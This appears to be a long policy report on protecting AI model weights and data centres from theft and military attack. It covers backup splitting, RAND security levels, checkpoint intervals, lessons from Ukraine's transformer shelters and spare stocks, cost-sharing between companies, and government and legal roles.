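The difference between the two methods has mattered more since December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced finding mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't say which algorithms were weak. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. But both companies brought forward their move to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. America's National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

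Large stored files are usually encrypted with a cipher called AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, but the attack doesn't affect systems in use. There is no public evidence that anyone can read a properly encrypted backup today without the key, but a backup may have to stay secret for years.

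A thief who steals an encrypted file can keep it until someone breaks the cipher. With an encrypted copy at each of five sites, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 9.6%. If the cipher later failed, any such theft would expose the model, even though the thief never had any part of the key. Splitting the file itself avoids this, because the secrecy of the parts doesn't depend on any cipher. The developer would still have to deliver the parts safely. If it sent every part over encrypted network links, an eavesdropper could record the traffic and reconstruct the file if that encryption was later broken.

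A developer that splits only the key should be able to change the encryption of every backup quickly, because re-encryption can't protect copies that have already been stolen. It needs a record of where each copy is and which algorithms protect it, and it should practise the change before it has to make it.

### Linked failures and working copies

The figures for split backups hold only if the five sites fail independently. If the developer rents all five from one cloud company, or one administrator has the passwords to all of them, a single event could expose or destroy every part. A 1% chance of exposing every part at once would raise the chance of theft from 0.4% to 1.4%, and a 5% chance of destroying every part at once would raise the chance of loss from 3.1% to about 8%. Adding more parts under the same arrangement would not reduce either of these shared risks.

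It is therefore better to store the parts with different companies, under different administrators and out of range of the same weapons. The customers who lost data in the Gulf had kept it only at the damaged sites. The choice of country matters too. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations based there. A developer that put two of the five parts in one such country might be giving the model to that country's government.

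Splitting a backup also does not protect weights in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that sensitive data must be unencrypted while chips compute with it, and the chips running a model must hold all of it between them. If a developer serves users from six sites and each has a 2% chance of theft, the chance that the weights are stolen from at least one is 11%. A split backup adds less than half a percentage point to that. Most of the risk comes from the working copies, and reducing it takes ordinary security at every site that runs the model.

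### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels for grading the security of model weights, based on how capable an attacker the defences could stop. They drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
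| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, encryption where practical |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for each full copy |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection |

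The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

That is now out of date for data centres that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can build such sites to level 5 with proven technology. The sites would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a developer that serves millions of people or changes its model every few weeks.

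Training at level 5 is further off. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025 that works with security staff from the leading developers. It wants developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard of March 2026 assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. Unsolved problems include how to vet staff without government help and whether any long-distance network link can be made safe enough.

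Outsiders can't tell how close each developer is, because no frontier developer is known to have published the level it has reached. A speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which falls short of level 2, but expected this to become less common. IAPS looked for a common standard to measure developers against and found none. Several are now in preparation, and the agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on the level 5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework for AI data centres.

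RAND's security levels measure protection against theft, so a developer could reach level 5 and still lose its only copy of the weights in a fire. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme that would also cover tampering and sabotage.

### Getting a backup out of a secure site

Measures that stop a thief from copying the weights also make it harder for their owner to back them up. For security level 4, RAND suggests hardware that limits total outgoing data each year to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights, so sending one full backup over the network would take 20 years.

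The draft standard for level 5 keeps the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building. Transfers that exceed an enclave's limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media, so a backup has to leave by courier. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must have the highest clearance. Even at level 3, RAND would require a senior executive to approve each full copy and would allow at most 20 people to make copies.

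Splitting the file fits well with these rules. The developer could divide it inside the enclave and give each part to a different courier, so that someone who robbed one courier would learn nothing about the weights.

Backing up keys is harder to reconcile with the rules, because RAND's level 5 forbids any alternative way of recovering a lost key. A spare key split into parts would seem to break this rule. A developer might be able to comply by never storing the whole key anywhere, so that combining the parts is the only way to use it, even routinely.

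The draft standard lists availability as a goal, but it has no section on contingency planning, the part of NIST's catalogue of security controls that covers backups. The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare, and developers are meant to take most other controls from existing standards. Until a later version covers backups, a developer aiming for level 5 will have to decide for itself how many backups to keep and where.

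### What the backup has to contain

Weights are no use without the code that describes how they fit together and the software that turns text into numbers the model can process. To resume an unfinished training run, the developer also needs a full checkpoint, which includes the training software's record of its recent adjustments and its place in the data. These additions make a checkpoint several times larger than the weights alone.

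Not all of this needs the same protection. Guo and Tomlinson say that collecting good training data, tracking its origins and preserving it are among the major investments in AI development. But much of the data comes from public sources, so losing it may be worse than having it stolen, and keeping three or four full copies is reasonable. Research methods are harder to back up because they exist partly in what staff know, as RAND notes in a later report that extends the five levels to such methods.

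The developer also needs proof that nobody has altered the backup. It can calculate a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The fingerprint is useless to a thief, so the developer can keep it in as many places as it likes. RAND recommends a similar check for the software that protects the weights, in which the developer frequently compares it with a read-only master copy.

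Fingerprints are especially important for split backups. If someone changed the third part in the earlier example from 16 to 18, combining it with the first part would give 6 instead of 7, with no sign of an error. A fingerprint of the correct result would reveal the error, and the developer could try another pair of parts. But a fingerprint can't show whether someone had tampered with the model before the developer saved it, which is a reason to also keep some older saves.

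Finally, the backup needs somewhere to run. If each chip has 0.25 terabytes of memory, a five-terabyte model needs 20 chips just to hold it, and many more to serve users or resume training. The recovery site also has to be as secure as the original, or the restored copy will be easier to steal. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't add level 5 protection to a building at short notice, so a developer that wants a level 5 recovery site has to start work on it years before an attack.

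An untested backup may fail when the developer needs it, but a full test creates another working copy of the weights. The developer could more safely rehearse the whole procedure, from collecting the parts to answering requests, with an openly published model of similar size. It could then check the real key parts by using them to unlock a small test file.

### How often to save

Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so training needs frequent checkpoints, though they don't recommend an interval. Most checkpoints can stay in the building, where they add little risk of theft, but an attack that destroys the building destroys them too. The developer has to decide separately how often to send a checkpoint to another site.

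An attack at a random moment destroys, on average, half the work done between two off-site saves. Saving more often reduces that loss but gives thieves more deliveries to intercept. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, with a 10% chance that an attack destroys the site during the run. Suppose also that each off-site save has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a theft, which would do as much harm as losing 1,000 days of training.

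| Days between off-site saves | Expected days lost to attack | Expected harm from theft, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 10.05 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 1.78 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 30 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.83 |

The best interval is

√(2 × length of run × chance of theft per save × harm from theft ÷ chance of attack)

or about 14 days here. Saving weekly or monthly is only slightly worse, so the developer doesn't need precise estimates, but saving daily would be a serious mistake.

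If a war within range raised the chance of an attack to 40%, the best interval would halve to seven days. Safer deliveries would also shorten it. If sending the parts by separate couriers cut the chance of theft per save to one in a million, the developer could save every day or two, as long as it could find enough couriers. When the run ends, it should send the finished weights off-site at once, because from then on an attack could destroy the whole result.

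## Shielding and stocking spares for power, cooling and chips

A developer can't back up a substation by sending a copy abroad, as it can with model weights. To keep power and cooling running through an attack, it has to shield the equipment, own spares or have another way of doing the same job. Ukraine has faced this choice since October 2022, when Russia began mass strikes on its power grid, and it has a fuller record than any other country of protecting scarce equipment under repeated partial attack. Russia had struck the grid 5,796 times by February 2026, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*.

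### How Ukraine chose what to shield

The first strikes mainly hit the high-voltage substations of Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the transmission grid, and caused the only nationwide blackout in Ukraine's history. In December 2022 the government told the military's general staff and the emergency service to design standard protective structures and list the grid's most important substations. In 2023 it assigned the work on 63 substations to Ukrenergo and 22 to the Restoration Agency, a state construction body, according to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025) by the news site Business Censor.

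Ukrenergo's large substations cover 20 to 70 hectares each, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025), so nobody could put a roof over a whole one. The planners kept the expensive protection for the autotransformers, the large transformers that link networks of different voltages, because they are valuable and hard to replace. There were three levels:

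- Level I consists of sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with stone or sand), which stop flying fragments.
- Level II is a reinforced-concrete shelter around each autotransformer, built to withstand attack drones.
- Level III is a large permanent structure, partly or wholly underground, meant to survive a direct hit by a single missile.

Ukrenergo's head, Vitalii Zaichenko, explains in Fakty's *Будівництво захисних споруд для енергооб’єктів України триває* (2026) that Level I was enough when Russian missiles landed somewhere on the site and only fragments reached the equipment. It was no longer enough once drones began to hit the transformers themselves, which are full of oil and catch fire at once. In October 2025, drones knocked out a transformer worth about $7 million at a substation that had only gabions, although it was supposed to have a concrete shelter. Member of parliament Oleksiy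 Kucherenko gave that figure in Komersant Ukrainian's *Kucherenko hinted at the involvement of Ukrenergo’s ex-management* (2025).

### What the shelters cost and how they held up

Ukrenergo paid an average of up to 120 million hryvnias (UAH) per transformer for Level II shelters, a little under $3 million at 42 hryvnias to the dollar. The Restoration Agency paid between UAH 200 million and UAH 500 million. According to Business Censor, a parliamentary inquiry led by Kucherenko found that Ukrenergo's prices were generally in line with the market and the agency's were three to four times higher.

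By mid-October 2025, 74 Ukrainian facilities had shelters, and Russia had destroyed one sheltered autotransformer, with a direct hit from a heavy missile. In Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025), Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research centre, uses these two numbers to calculate that the shelters are 98% effective. His figure is the share of sheltered facilities that had not lost a transformer, including any that Russia never attacked, so it doesn't measure how likely a shelter is to survive a hit.

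The histories of individual sites are better evidence. Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level protection for energy facilities is 99% effective* (2025) reports that some substations took 13 to 15 direct hits and kept working, and Zaichenko says that one withstood more than 20 drones. The inquiry lists one transformer that was destroyed in a Restoration Agency shelter, so the agency's head, Serhii Sukhomlyn, overstates when he says in Radio Svoboda's *Будуємо другий рівень захисту на 120 об’єктах* that none has been.

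Sukhomlyn concedes that no shelter would survive two Iskander ballistic missiles. By November 2026 Ukraine had 235 Level II structures, and in the previous six months a ballistic missile had hit a sheltered site only once, according to UA.News' *W ciągu pół roku odnotowano tylko jeden przypadek trafienia obiektu energetycznego*. There is therefore strong evidence that the shelters protect against drones, but little evidence of how they perform against ballistic missiles.

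The Restoration Agency signed contracts worth UAH 98.26 billion for Level III protection at 22 substations, or about $106 million each. Foreign partners saw no point in financing an untested design on that scale, and work at most sites stopped in the summer of 2024. By October 2025 the agency had not finished any of them. The agency's accounts show it had spent at least UAH 16 billion on Level III by the end of November 2025, while Kucherenko puts the waste at UAH 9 billion in Komersant Ukrainian's *9 billion thrown into the air* (2025). At Ukrenergo's average price, the full value of the contracts would have bought about 800 Level II shelters, several times the number of large transformers Ukrenergo has.

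### Why a third of the transformers could be enough

Ukrenergo has 160 to 180 large transformers in the territory Ukraine controls. Its former head, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, says in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025) that together they can carry two to three times what the country consumes, because Soviet engineers designed the grid for about three times today's demand. If capacity is 2.5 times consumption, the country needs only 40% of its transformers. More than 70, or about 41% of 170, had shelters by November 2025. Kudrytskyi concludes that even if Russia destroyed every unsheltered transformer, the rest would still cover all or nearly all of winter demand.

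This wrongly treats the grid as a single pool. On 7 November 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used, but that strikes on substations and power lines had left Kyiv and several other regions short (Outlook India, *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*). A surplus in the west is little help to the east when the lines between them are full or broken. Troieshchyna, a district of Kyiv with 260,000 inhabitants, depends on one high-voltage substation and one power plant (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, *Lessons from last winter*, 2026). Attacks have also reduced the surplus (EUISS, *Empowering Ukraine*, 2026).

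So Kudrytskyi's point holds for the country as a whole, but not for every part of it. Zaichenko put it more carefully in April 2026, saying that sheltered transformers had enough capacity in almost all regions.

### Delays, kickbacks and new targets

Ukrenergo began building Level II shelters in the second half of 2023 and was still building them three years later. It blamed design changes prompted by new military data and a long argument with the emergency service, which agreed to a single set of requirements only in August 2024. Builders also had to wait for planned shutdowns, because the transformers can't all be switched off at once. Kharchenko adds that "almost everyone relaxed" after an easy winter in 2024. By October 2026, crews had finished nearly 120 of the 170 sites then on the list, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has begun strengthening security at 170 Ukrenergo substations*.

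Corruption slowed the work at the nuclear power company, Energoatom. On recordings released by anti-corruption investigators, people involved in its contracts for protective structures discuss raising their kickback from 10% to 15%. *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026) reports that the substations serving the nuclear plants were still largely unprotected in August. Regional electricity companies were held back because the regulator that sets their prices had allowed nothing for shelters.

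In 2026 Ukraine's government classified the prices it pays for shelters to protect energy facilities, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine has classified the prices for the protection of energy facilities*. A rival could learn little from these prices about where to strike, but outsiders need them to spot another contract at four times the market rate.

Meanwhile Russia changed its targets. In the first winter it tried to cut power to the whole country by attacking Ukrenergo's substations, and from the second it also attacked power plants. In autumn 2025 it turned to the small substations of regional companies and railways, few of which had any protection. Shelters probably explain only part of this change. Kudrytskyi points out that Russia launched 400 attack drones at energy sites in the whole first winter and now launches as many in one night, so it has enough to attack smaller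 targets.

By October 2026 Russia was also using faster, jet-powered drones, some with a warhead designed to bring down pylons, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine’s energy grid this winter*. Ukraine can't easily shield power lines, but crews can restore a damaged line within 24 hours, so it is reasonable to leave the lines unshielded and keep repair crews ready.

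Another new target was the building that houses a substation's relay panels, which control and protect the rest of the equipment. If the panels burn, the substation stops working, even if its transformer is well sheltered. Ukrenergo has therefore started putting concrete around control equipment too, and it has buried the relay building at one substation.

That seems to be the project behind reports that Ukraine is moving substations underground. In February 2026 the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* described one substation as finished and a second as under way, at tens of millions of dollars each. According to Zaichenko's later account, Ukrenergo had not buried a whole large substation, which he calls extremely difficult. Aris puts the cost of sheltering about 100 key substations at $100 million. This can't mean full burial either,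 because at tens of millions each, 100 substations would cost billions.

As recently as December 2024, a Ukrenergo official thought it was too early to bury substations, citing the cost and the risk that a precision weapon could do irreparable damage (NV, *Ukrenergo assesses underground substations as part of security plans*, 2024). Stubbe and colleagues estimate that an underground substation costs roughly three times as much as an ordinary one. They recommend burying only the switchgear, controls and cable exits, and only at the most important sites.

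### Where an AI site differs from a grid

An AI site depends on much the same transformers and switchgear as a grid, so the Ukrainian method of sheltering the part that takes longest to replace applies directly. A chip hall is a different problem because it is large, and its closest equivalent in Ukraine is a power plant. Sukhomlyn estimates that enclosing one large thermal plant would take about five years and tens of billions of hryvnias, and calls the idea "absolutely unrealistic". Plant owners instead protect individual parts, so that a damaged plant can keep running at reduced output, and put most of their effort into repairs. Repairs are harder in a chip hall because a burned processor can't be patched the way a boiler can.

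The other big difference is that Ukraine had surplus transformers, so it could shelter 41% of them and hope to keep nearly all of its supply. Few owners leave chips idle, so a developer that sheltered 41% of its chips would keep only 41% of its compute if the rest were destroyed. The developer may have some surplus transformers, generators and chillers, and for those it could follow Ukraine's approach, sheltering as many as the site needs to run and leaving the extras unsheltered.

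Cooling equipment is hard to shelter because it has to release heat to the open air and would stop working inside a sealed concrete box. Novyny.LIVE's *Россия усилила атаки на энергетику* (2026) reports that Ukrenergo also can't enclose some parts of its substations, for technical reasons. Walls and netting still help against fragments and some drones. The IEA's *Energy System Resilience* (2026) reports tests in which Level I and Level II protection each cut damage from indirect hits by about half.

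Developers are constantly building new campuses, so they can pour protective walls before the transformers arrive, whereas Ukraine had to build around equipment that was already carrying current. The IEA found that adding the highest level of protection to an existing site is extremely difficult, slow and costly, and advises building it in from the start. Developers who don't build the walls at first can at least leave enough room between transformers to add them later.

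### Feeds and generators

A second power feed protects a site much better if it has its own substation. A second line into the same substation prevents an outage of about a day, because crews can repair a broken line that quickly. A second substation could prevent an outage of 30 months, the time it takes to replace a main transformer. But the substations have to be far enough apart, because an attack can hit several at once. On the night of 10 November 2026, Russia hit six major substations in four regions, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia strikes 6 major power substations, causing outages across Ukraine*. Two feeds from the same regional grid would not have helped a site much if the whole region had lost power.

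Generating power on site avoids that problem, and several small units survive better than one large one. In Ukraine, attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of the capacity of large central power plants but only 7% of small, scattered generation, according to the IEA. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of small plants, because Russia attacked the large ones first, and jet-powered drones have since made small ones easier to hit. Still, if a site has ten 20-megawatt engines instead of a single 200-megawatt turbine, a hit that would have stopped the turbine removes only a tenth of the site's power. If the engines all share one gas pipe, however, the rival can stop all ten by cutting it.

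Batteries can't power a whole AI site for long. In 2025 DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, built a 400-megawatt-hour battery system across six locations for €125 million. It would run a 200-megawatt AI site for two hours, long enough to save a checkpoint and shut down properly. The same system could run 2% of the chips, drawing 4 megawatts, for about four days. That might be long enough to move the hospital service in the earlier examples to another site.

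### Cooling loops and fire walls

A burst pipe can stop every chip at a site if all the halls share one water circuit, but only a quarter of them if four halls have separate circuits. A shared circuit copes better with breakdowns, since any chiller can serve any hall. A developer can keep that advantage by joining separate circuits with valves that stay shut in wartime or close automatically when the pressure drops. It should also place the chillers for different halls on different sides of the site, or one explosion could damage them all.

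Fire separation works in a similar way. Suppose a site holds 40% of a developer's compute, and a fire destroys every chip in the hall where it starts. If new chips are running after 10 months, the fire causes a loss of 400 capacity-months with one hall, but 100 with four equal halls that fire can't spread between. A rival would then have to hit all four halls to cause the full loss.

Fighting a fire can cut the power to a whole site and cause water damage, as happened at Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Besides walls, each hall therefore needs its own electrical cut-off and drains, so that a crew can switch off and flood one hall while the others keep running. Transformers in the yard outside also need fire walls between them, because they contain flammable oil. Without these walls, a backup transformer could burn along with the one it was meant to replace.

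### Spare transformers

Ukrainian crews have often restored transmission equipment within hours or days, but Stubbe and colleagues found that spare parts had become one of the main bottlenecks. Repeated attacks use up spares quickly. DTEK has repaired some facilities dozens of times, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026).

A spare is useful only if it fits. Lithuania gave Ukraine two large autotransformers that crews could install immediately, because both countries had inherited the same voltages from the Soviet grid. Much of the other donated equipment needed extra engineering first. Austria's grid operator has cut its range of large transformers to four standard designs, partly so that it needs fewer kinds of spare. A developer could standardise more easily than a country, by ordering one design for all its new sites.

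Spares also have to survive the attack. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) recommends keeping stocks both in Ukraine and in neighbouring countries, so that Russia can't reach all of them. For a developer with sites in a region at risk, storing spares across the border is safer than storing them beside the substation. They will take longer to arrive, so the developer should arrange heavy transport and customs papers in advance.

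### Why storing chips rarely makes sense

Storing a spare transformer only costs money, but storing spare chips also means losing the computing they could have done. If replacement chips take nine months to deliver and one to install, having spares in storage shortens an outage from ten months to one, which saves nine months of the spares' output. But keeping them idle for a year loses twelve months of output. The developer would therefore lose compute by storing chips for a year even if it knew that an attack was coming at the end of it.

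Running chips at another site is almost always better than storing them as spares, because they are just as far from the explosion and do useful work in the meantime. The same applies to a state that could never buy replacements because of export controls, provided it has another site that can run them.

Stored chips also lose value as newer ones appear. If new chips did the same work for 30% less each year, a chip would be worth about half its original price after two years in storage. The current shortage has slowed this fall in value, but the shortage may not last.

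Storing chips makes sense in two cases. Chips that arrive before their building has power can't work yet, so the developer might as well keep them away from the building site. And when the developer replaces old racks, it could keep them instead of selling them. Pumps, network switches and coolant units are like transformers in that the site already has as many as it can use, so an extra one in a warehouse costs only its price.

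### A spare or a shelter for one substation

Suppose a site holds 40% of a developer's compute and gets all its power through one main transformer. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- A replacement takes 30 months, so losing the transformer costs 1,200 capacity-months.
- A shelter costs $3 million, about Ukrenergo's average. It stops 95% of drone strikes and 10% of ballistic missiles.
- A spare costs $7 million, Kucherenko's figure for the transformer lost in 2025. The developer stores it out of range, and crews install it in two months.
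- The rival aims only at the transformer.

The 10% figure is a guess, but the 95% figure is a cautious estimate based on the Ukrainian record, in which the inquiry found no case of a drone defeating a finished shelter.

Against one drone, the shelter saves 95% of the 1,200 capacity-months that would otherwise be lost, or 1,140, at a cost of about $2,600 per capacity-month saved. The spare cuts the outage to two months and the loss to 80 capacity-months, so it saves 1,120 at $6,250 each.

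Suppose a second drone strikes six months after the first. The developer orders a new transformer on the day of the first strike and installs the spare two months later, but the second strike destroys the spare. The site is then offline for another 24 months until the new transformer arrives. The total loss is 80 + 960 = 1,040 capacity-months, so spending $7 million has saved only 160 capacity-months.

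| Attack on the transformer | Cost per capacity-month saved: shelter | Spare | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | $2,600 | $6,300 | $8,400 |
| One ballistic missile | $25,000 | $6,300 | $8,900 |
| Two drones, six months apart | $2,800 | $43,800 | $8,400 |

The shelter is better value against drones, especially if they attack repeatedly, and the spare is better value against a single missile. If the developer expects one strike but doesn't know the weapon, the shelter is better value unless the chance of a missile is above about 65%. Buying both is never the cheapest option in the table, but it is the only one that always costs at most $9,000 per capacity-month. $10 million is a small sum for a site this important, and a developer that can't rule out any of these attacks should probably pay it.

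These figures assume that the attack happens. If it has a 10% chance of happening, every figure in the table is ten times as high, but their order stays the same.

The price of the shelter matters more. Against one drone, the shelter is the better buy only if it costs less than about $7 million (UAH 300 million), and the Restoration Agency has paid both more and less than that. A spare transformer looks better if the developer can sell it afterwards, which should be easy while transformers are scarce. A resale price above about $4 million would make the spare cheaper even against one drone. A spare also covers ordinary breakdowns, which a shelter does not prevent.

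Neither purchase helps if the rival hits the circuit breaker or the relay panels instead, so the developer also needs a spare breaker and concrete around the panels.

The answer also changes when several sites can share a spare. Suppose the developer has already dealt with its large site and has six small ones left, each with 10% of its compute and an identical transformer. Six shelters cost $18 million, while one shared spare still costs $7 million. If a drone hits one site, the shelters save 285 capacity-months at about $63,000 per capacity-month, and the spare saves 280 at $25,000. The spare is still cheaper per capacity-month if drones hit two sites at once, although it can restore only one of them. If they hit three, the shelters become cheaper than the spare, at about $21,000 per capacity-month.

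## Dividing the work between developers and governments

A developer ranks its assets by what it would itself lose, mainly revenue, equipment and its lead over competitors. A government also has to count the losses of everyone else who depends on the same sites. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), congressional testimony by the retired admiral Mark Montgomery, shows how widely companies share that dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the data-centre market. In October 2025 a configuration error in one Amazon region caused an outage that lasted less than a day but disrupted banks, an airline, telephone companies and payment apps.

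A developer may protect its next training run first, because a competitor would overtake it if the run failed. Its government may care little which domestic company leads, but care a great deal about a hospital service that earns the developer almost nothing. The government also has to consider suppliers and substations that many companies use but none of them owns. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security because part of the harm from a breach falls on the rest of society.

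### Three companies and one substation

Suppose companies A, B and C each have one site in the same region, and all three get their power from a substation owned by the electricity company. There is a 10% chance that a rival makes one strike, aimed at whichever target would cost the three companies the most in total. A hit on a site costs its owner $300 million. A hit on the substation costs each company $80 million, or $240 million in total. A shelter always protects what it covers, and costs $5 million for a site or $12 million for the substation.

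With no shelters, the rival picks one of the three sites at random, so each company's expected loss is 10% × ⅓ × $300 million, or $10 million. Company A can avoid this loss by spending $5 million on a shelter. The rival then chooses between B and C, and their expected losses rise to $15 million each. If B also builds a shelter, C's expected loss rises to $30 million, so C builds one too, and the rival attacks the substation instead.

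| What the companies protect | Expected loss ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A's site | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| A's and B's sites | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| All three sites | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| All three sites and the substation | 0 | 27 | 27 |

Every company made a sensible choice, but together they are $9 million worse off than if nobody had built anything. Protecting the substation would cost $12 million and save each company $8 million, so it isn't worthwhile for any one of them to pay for it alone. If the three companies split the cost, each would pay $4 million to save $8 million.

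The substation might also supply a town. If the rival counted the town's losses as another $100 million of damage, it would attack the substation from the start, and the three private shelters would achieve nothing.

Three companies might agree on how to split the cost of the shelter, but thirty probably wouldn't, because each could wait for the others to pay. The companies also can't build on the electricity company's land without its consent. A regulator or government can solve both problems by requiring the shelter and dividing the cost.

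American politicians are already debating who should pay for the grid. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill directing state regulators to consider charging large data centres the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked it. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, describes a stricter proposal that would make sites above 50 megawatts pay for the power and infrastructure that serve them. The debate is about the cost of supplying electricity, so it isn't clear that protective concrete around a transformer would count, though a future bill could easily include it.

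### What only a government can do

Owners can shelter their equipment, but they can't provide their own air defence. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) quotes a former federal prosecutor who says there is very little a data centre can do about a bomb from a fighter jet. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* makes the more general point that technology companies "are still just companies".

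In the United States, stopping even small drones is largely a job for the authorities, because jamming one can break criminal law and disrupt passing aircraft. The SAFER SKIES Act lets trained state and local police stop drones that threaten critical infrastructure, but by July 2026 officers from only 46 agencies had taken the required course, according to *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026). Crenshaw and Roberti write for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which wants more training sites.

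The Chamber also wants the government to confirm that owners may detect drones by their radio signals. A proposed aviation rule would let owners apply for flight restrictions over their sites, but would require them to be able to receive the identification signals that law-abiding drones broadcast. Separate guidance seems to treat some radio detection as illegal interception. Until the government resolves this, an owner can rely on radar, cameras and microphones, which the current rules clearly allow.

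In November five federal departments agreed on a common process for testing and deploying anti-drone systems, but they did not publish the agreement (DefenseScoop, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, 2026). All these measures are better suited to stopping a few drones launched nearby than a military raid like those in the Gulf, so a developer shouldn't count them as air defence when estimating a rival's attack capacity.

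Governments also have intelligence that companies lack, but they need a way to pass it on. Montgomery says that in 2025 the Department of Homeland Security suspended the council that gave companies legal protection when they discussed weaknesses with officials. Industry leaders then cancelled meetings and withheld findings. The department had not replaced the council by April 2026, although the FBI has increased its contact with data-centre owners.

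A government can also move an order for scarce equipment, such as transformers, to the front of the queue. The United States can do this under the Defense Production Act, and American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes a bill, H.R. 5927, that would extend the Act's powers to designated AI projects. A priority order doesn't increase the supply, so another buyer has to wait longer. Priority should therefore follow the state's ranking rather than the developer's. A substation that serves three sites and a town would normally come before one that serves a single campus.

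The table shows a reasonable division of the work.

| Task | Developer or site operator | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping drones and missiles | Detect small drones, shelter equipment | Shoot down or jam, restrict flights |
| Warning | Agree in advance what each warning triggers | Collect intelligence and pass it on |
| Scarce equipment | Buy spares, use standard designs | Decide whose orders come first |
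| Shared substations | Pay a share, report how much each site depends on them | Require protection and divide the cost |
| Pooling compute after an attack | Agree on the transfer and rehearse it | Order it, and protect essential services |
| Model weights | Keep safe copies, control access | Share threat information, help vet staff |

### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States sorts its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency. Data centres have no sector of their own and fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. A House subcommittee held a hearing on 29 April 2026 about whether to change this. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the present system doesn't make clear which agency should lead the response to an attack, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*.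 Three of the four witnesses favoured some form of separate recognition, and one of them, Montgomery, suggested combining data centres with cloud providers. The fourth said the government already included data centres in its discussions with industry.

A separate sector might change less than its supporters hope. The cybersecurity agency CISA already leads both sectors that data centres belong to, and it would also lead the new one under the American Security Project's plan. Unless CISA gets more staff, adding a sector would mostly produce another overdue plan. Montgomery says that CISA has a 40% vacancy rate in key areas and faces a proposed budget cut of $707 million. Bloomberg Government reports that a government shutdown halted CISA's study of how a data-centre failure could spread to hospitals and other services.

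For now, American owners largely set their own standards. The American Security Project finds no general federal rule requiring background checks for people with access to AI data centres, though sites that host federal systems must meet federal security requirements. A rule requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027 and to cover most larger companies in the 16 existing sectors, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Large data-centre companies would therefore probably have to report even without a sector of their own. Because the rule is about cyber incidents, it may not cover trespassing at a substation or a drone attack that misses its target.

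Britain named data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, as Power Magazine notes. More than a year and a half later, in April 2026, it was still considering new cybersecurity requirements for them. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, by contrast, requires data-centre companies to manage risks to their systems, including physical risks, and to report significant incidents. Australia's critical infrastructure law also covers data storage and processing, and requires the companies responsible for critical sites to maintain a risk management programme.

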